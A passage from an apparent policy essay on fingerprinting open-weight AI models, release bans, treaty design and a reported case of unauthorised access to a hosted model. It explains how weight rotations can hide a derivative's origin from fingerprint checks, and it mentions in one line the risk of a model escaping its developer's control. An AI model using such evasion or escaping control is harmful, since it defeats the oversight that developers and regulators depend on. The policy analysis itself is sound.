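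If they have both sets of weights, they can usually do so. The simplest method treats each table of weights as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A value of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Two separately trained tables with 4,096 rows and columns would typically score within about 0.0002 of zero. If fine-tuning made changes to one of them that were 5 percent as large as the original weights, the new table would score about 0.999 against the old one.

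A merged LoRA adapter leaves an even clearer trace. Subtracting the original table from the adapted one gives

W′ − W = UV

In the earlier LoRA example, the result has 4,096 rows, but every row is a combination of the same eight. Independent training would almost never produce that pattern.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rewrite its weights without changing its answers. For instance, part of each layer compares words by means of two tables, Q and K, and only the product QᵀK affects the result. Multiplying both tables by the same rotation R makes them look quite different, but

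(RQ)ᵀ(RK) = QᵀRᵀRK = QᵀK

An inspector can check whether one model was derived from another by comparing products of their weight matrices. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023) builds a fingerprint from similar products. For a model available only as a service, a developer can plant unusual answers to secret questions before release and later check whether the service gives them, but further training may erase the planted answers.

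Fingerprints cannot show who made a derivative, and they cannot identify one that its maker keeps private. Comparing weights also fails to detect distillation, because the new model learns to copy the old one's answers and contains none of its weights. When a criminal adapts a lawfully released model, tracing the derivative back to the developer doesn't show that the developer broke the rule. It may show that testers underestimated the ceiling, which would help them set the margin for the next release.

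Fingerprints may be most useful before publication. Testers could register a digital fingerprint of each set of weights that passes. When someone uploaded a large model, the hosting site would compute its fingerprint and publish the file immediately if it matched a registered one. Otherwise, the site would compare the weights with those of permitted models. A close match would indicate a derivative, which a ceiling rule allows, and the site would hold any other model for testing. Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, could both run this check. It would not stop people from sharing weights by torrent, but it would catch careless developers and delay anonymous leaks on the sites that most people use.

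### What would a ban involve?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend heavily on who the ban would apply to.

A ban on publishing weights applies to the few companies that can train advanced models. A ban on distribution applies to hosting sites and cloud companies, which are more numerous but still identifiable. A ban on downloading or keeping weights applies to everyone with a computer, and enforcing it would mean searching private machines. A ceiling rule needs the ban on publishing, and a ban on distribution can support it. A ban on possession would add little and would be about as intrusive as policing fine-tuning directly.

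A ban on publishing weights would limit a country's digital sovereignty by cutting it off from newer models. A ban on distribution could also take away existing models if the country runs them on a foreign company's servers. A treaty could exempt models that were lawful when published.

Several writers would regulate open models without banning them outright. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A company can meet that duty for a closed model by monitoring users, but must meet it before release for an open one. If it cannot, it may not publish the model, just as under a ceiling. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes rules for whoever controls each decision, and would block a release only on extraordinary evidence that other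 safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time. A successful adversarial fine-tune in biology might meet that standard, but a high score on a hacking test probably would not, since defenders can still patch software after a release.

### What a release limit leaves alone

Even perfect compliance would not affect models that are already public. People could keep fine-tuning GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss with ever better methods.

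A treaty limiting release would also not affect what a government does with unreleased models. A state could fine-tune one for cyberattack, give it to its intelligence services and never publish anything. This might make the treaty attractive to both governments, since it would keep dangerous models away from terrorists without restricting their own programmes. Countries without such models could reasonably ask what they would gain.

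Hosted services would also continue under a release limit, and outsiders sometimes gain unauthorised access to them. In April 2026 a group did so with Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group used earlier leaks about the company's practices to guess where to find the model. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when the story appeared. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. A release limit preserves a company's ability to cut off access but doesn't ensure that the company uses it well.

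### Can it replace limits on training?

Whether a release limit could replace a cap on training depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A release limit directly addresses the danger that a small group will use a downloaded model to make a pathogen, and a cap on training would forbid far more than necessary to prevent that. But a government could misuse its own model, or a model could escape its developer's control, before anyone publishes the weights. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to address these last two dangers, so a release limit could not replace the treaty.

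A treaty that limits training would still need to limit release, because each stronger model a company publishes gives unmonitored fine-tuning a more capable starting point. If the treaty capped new training but let companies publish every model they had already trained, anyone could soon download the strongest existing models.

A release limit can work without a cap on training, but it would work better if governments knew which models existed. They could require developers to register large training runs and report where they store the resulting weights. Each government would then know which unreleased models the other side had to guard. If developers had also deposited fingerprints of their models, inspectors could compare them with any weights that later appeared on an anonymous account. Registration would require more openness than either government has offered so far, though much less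 than allowing inspectors into every data centre. A state could still hide a training run, and the other side might discover it only when the weights leaked.
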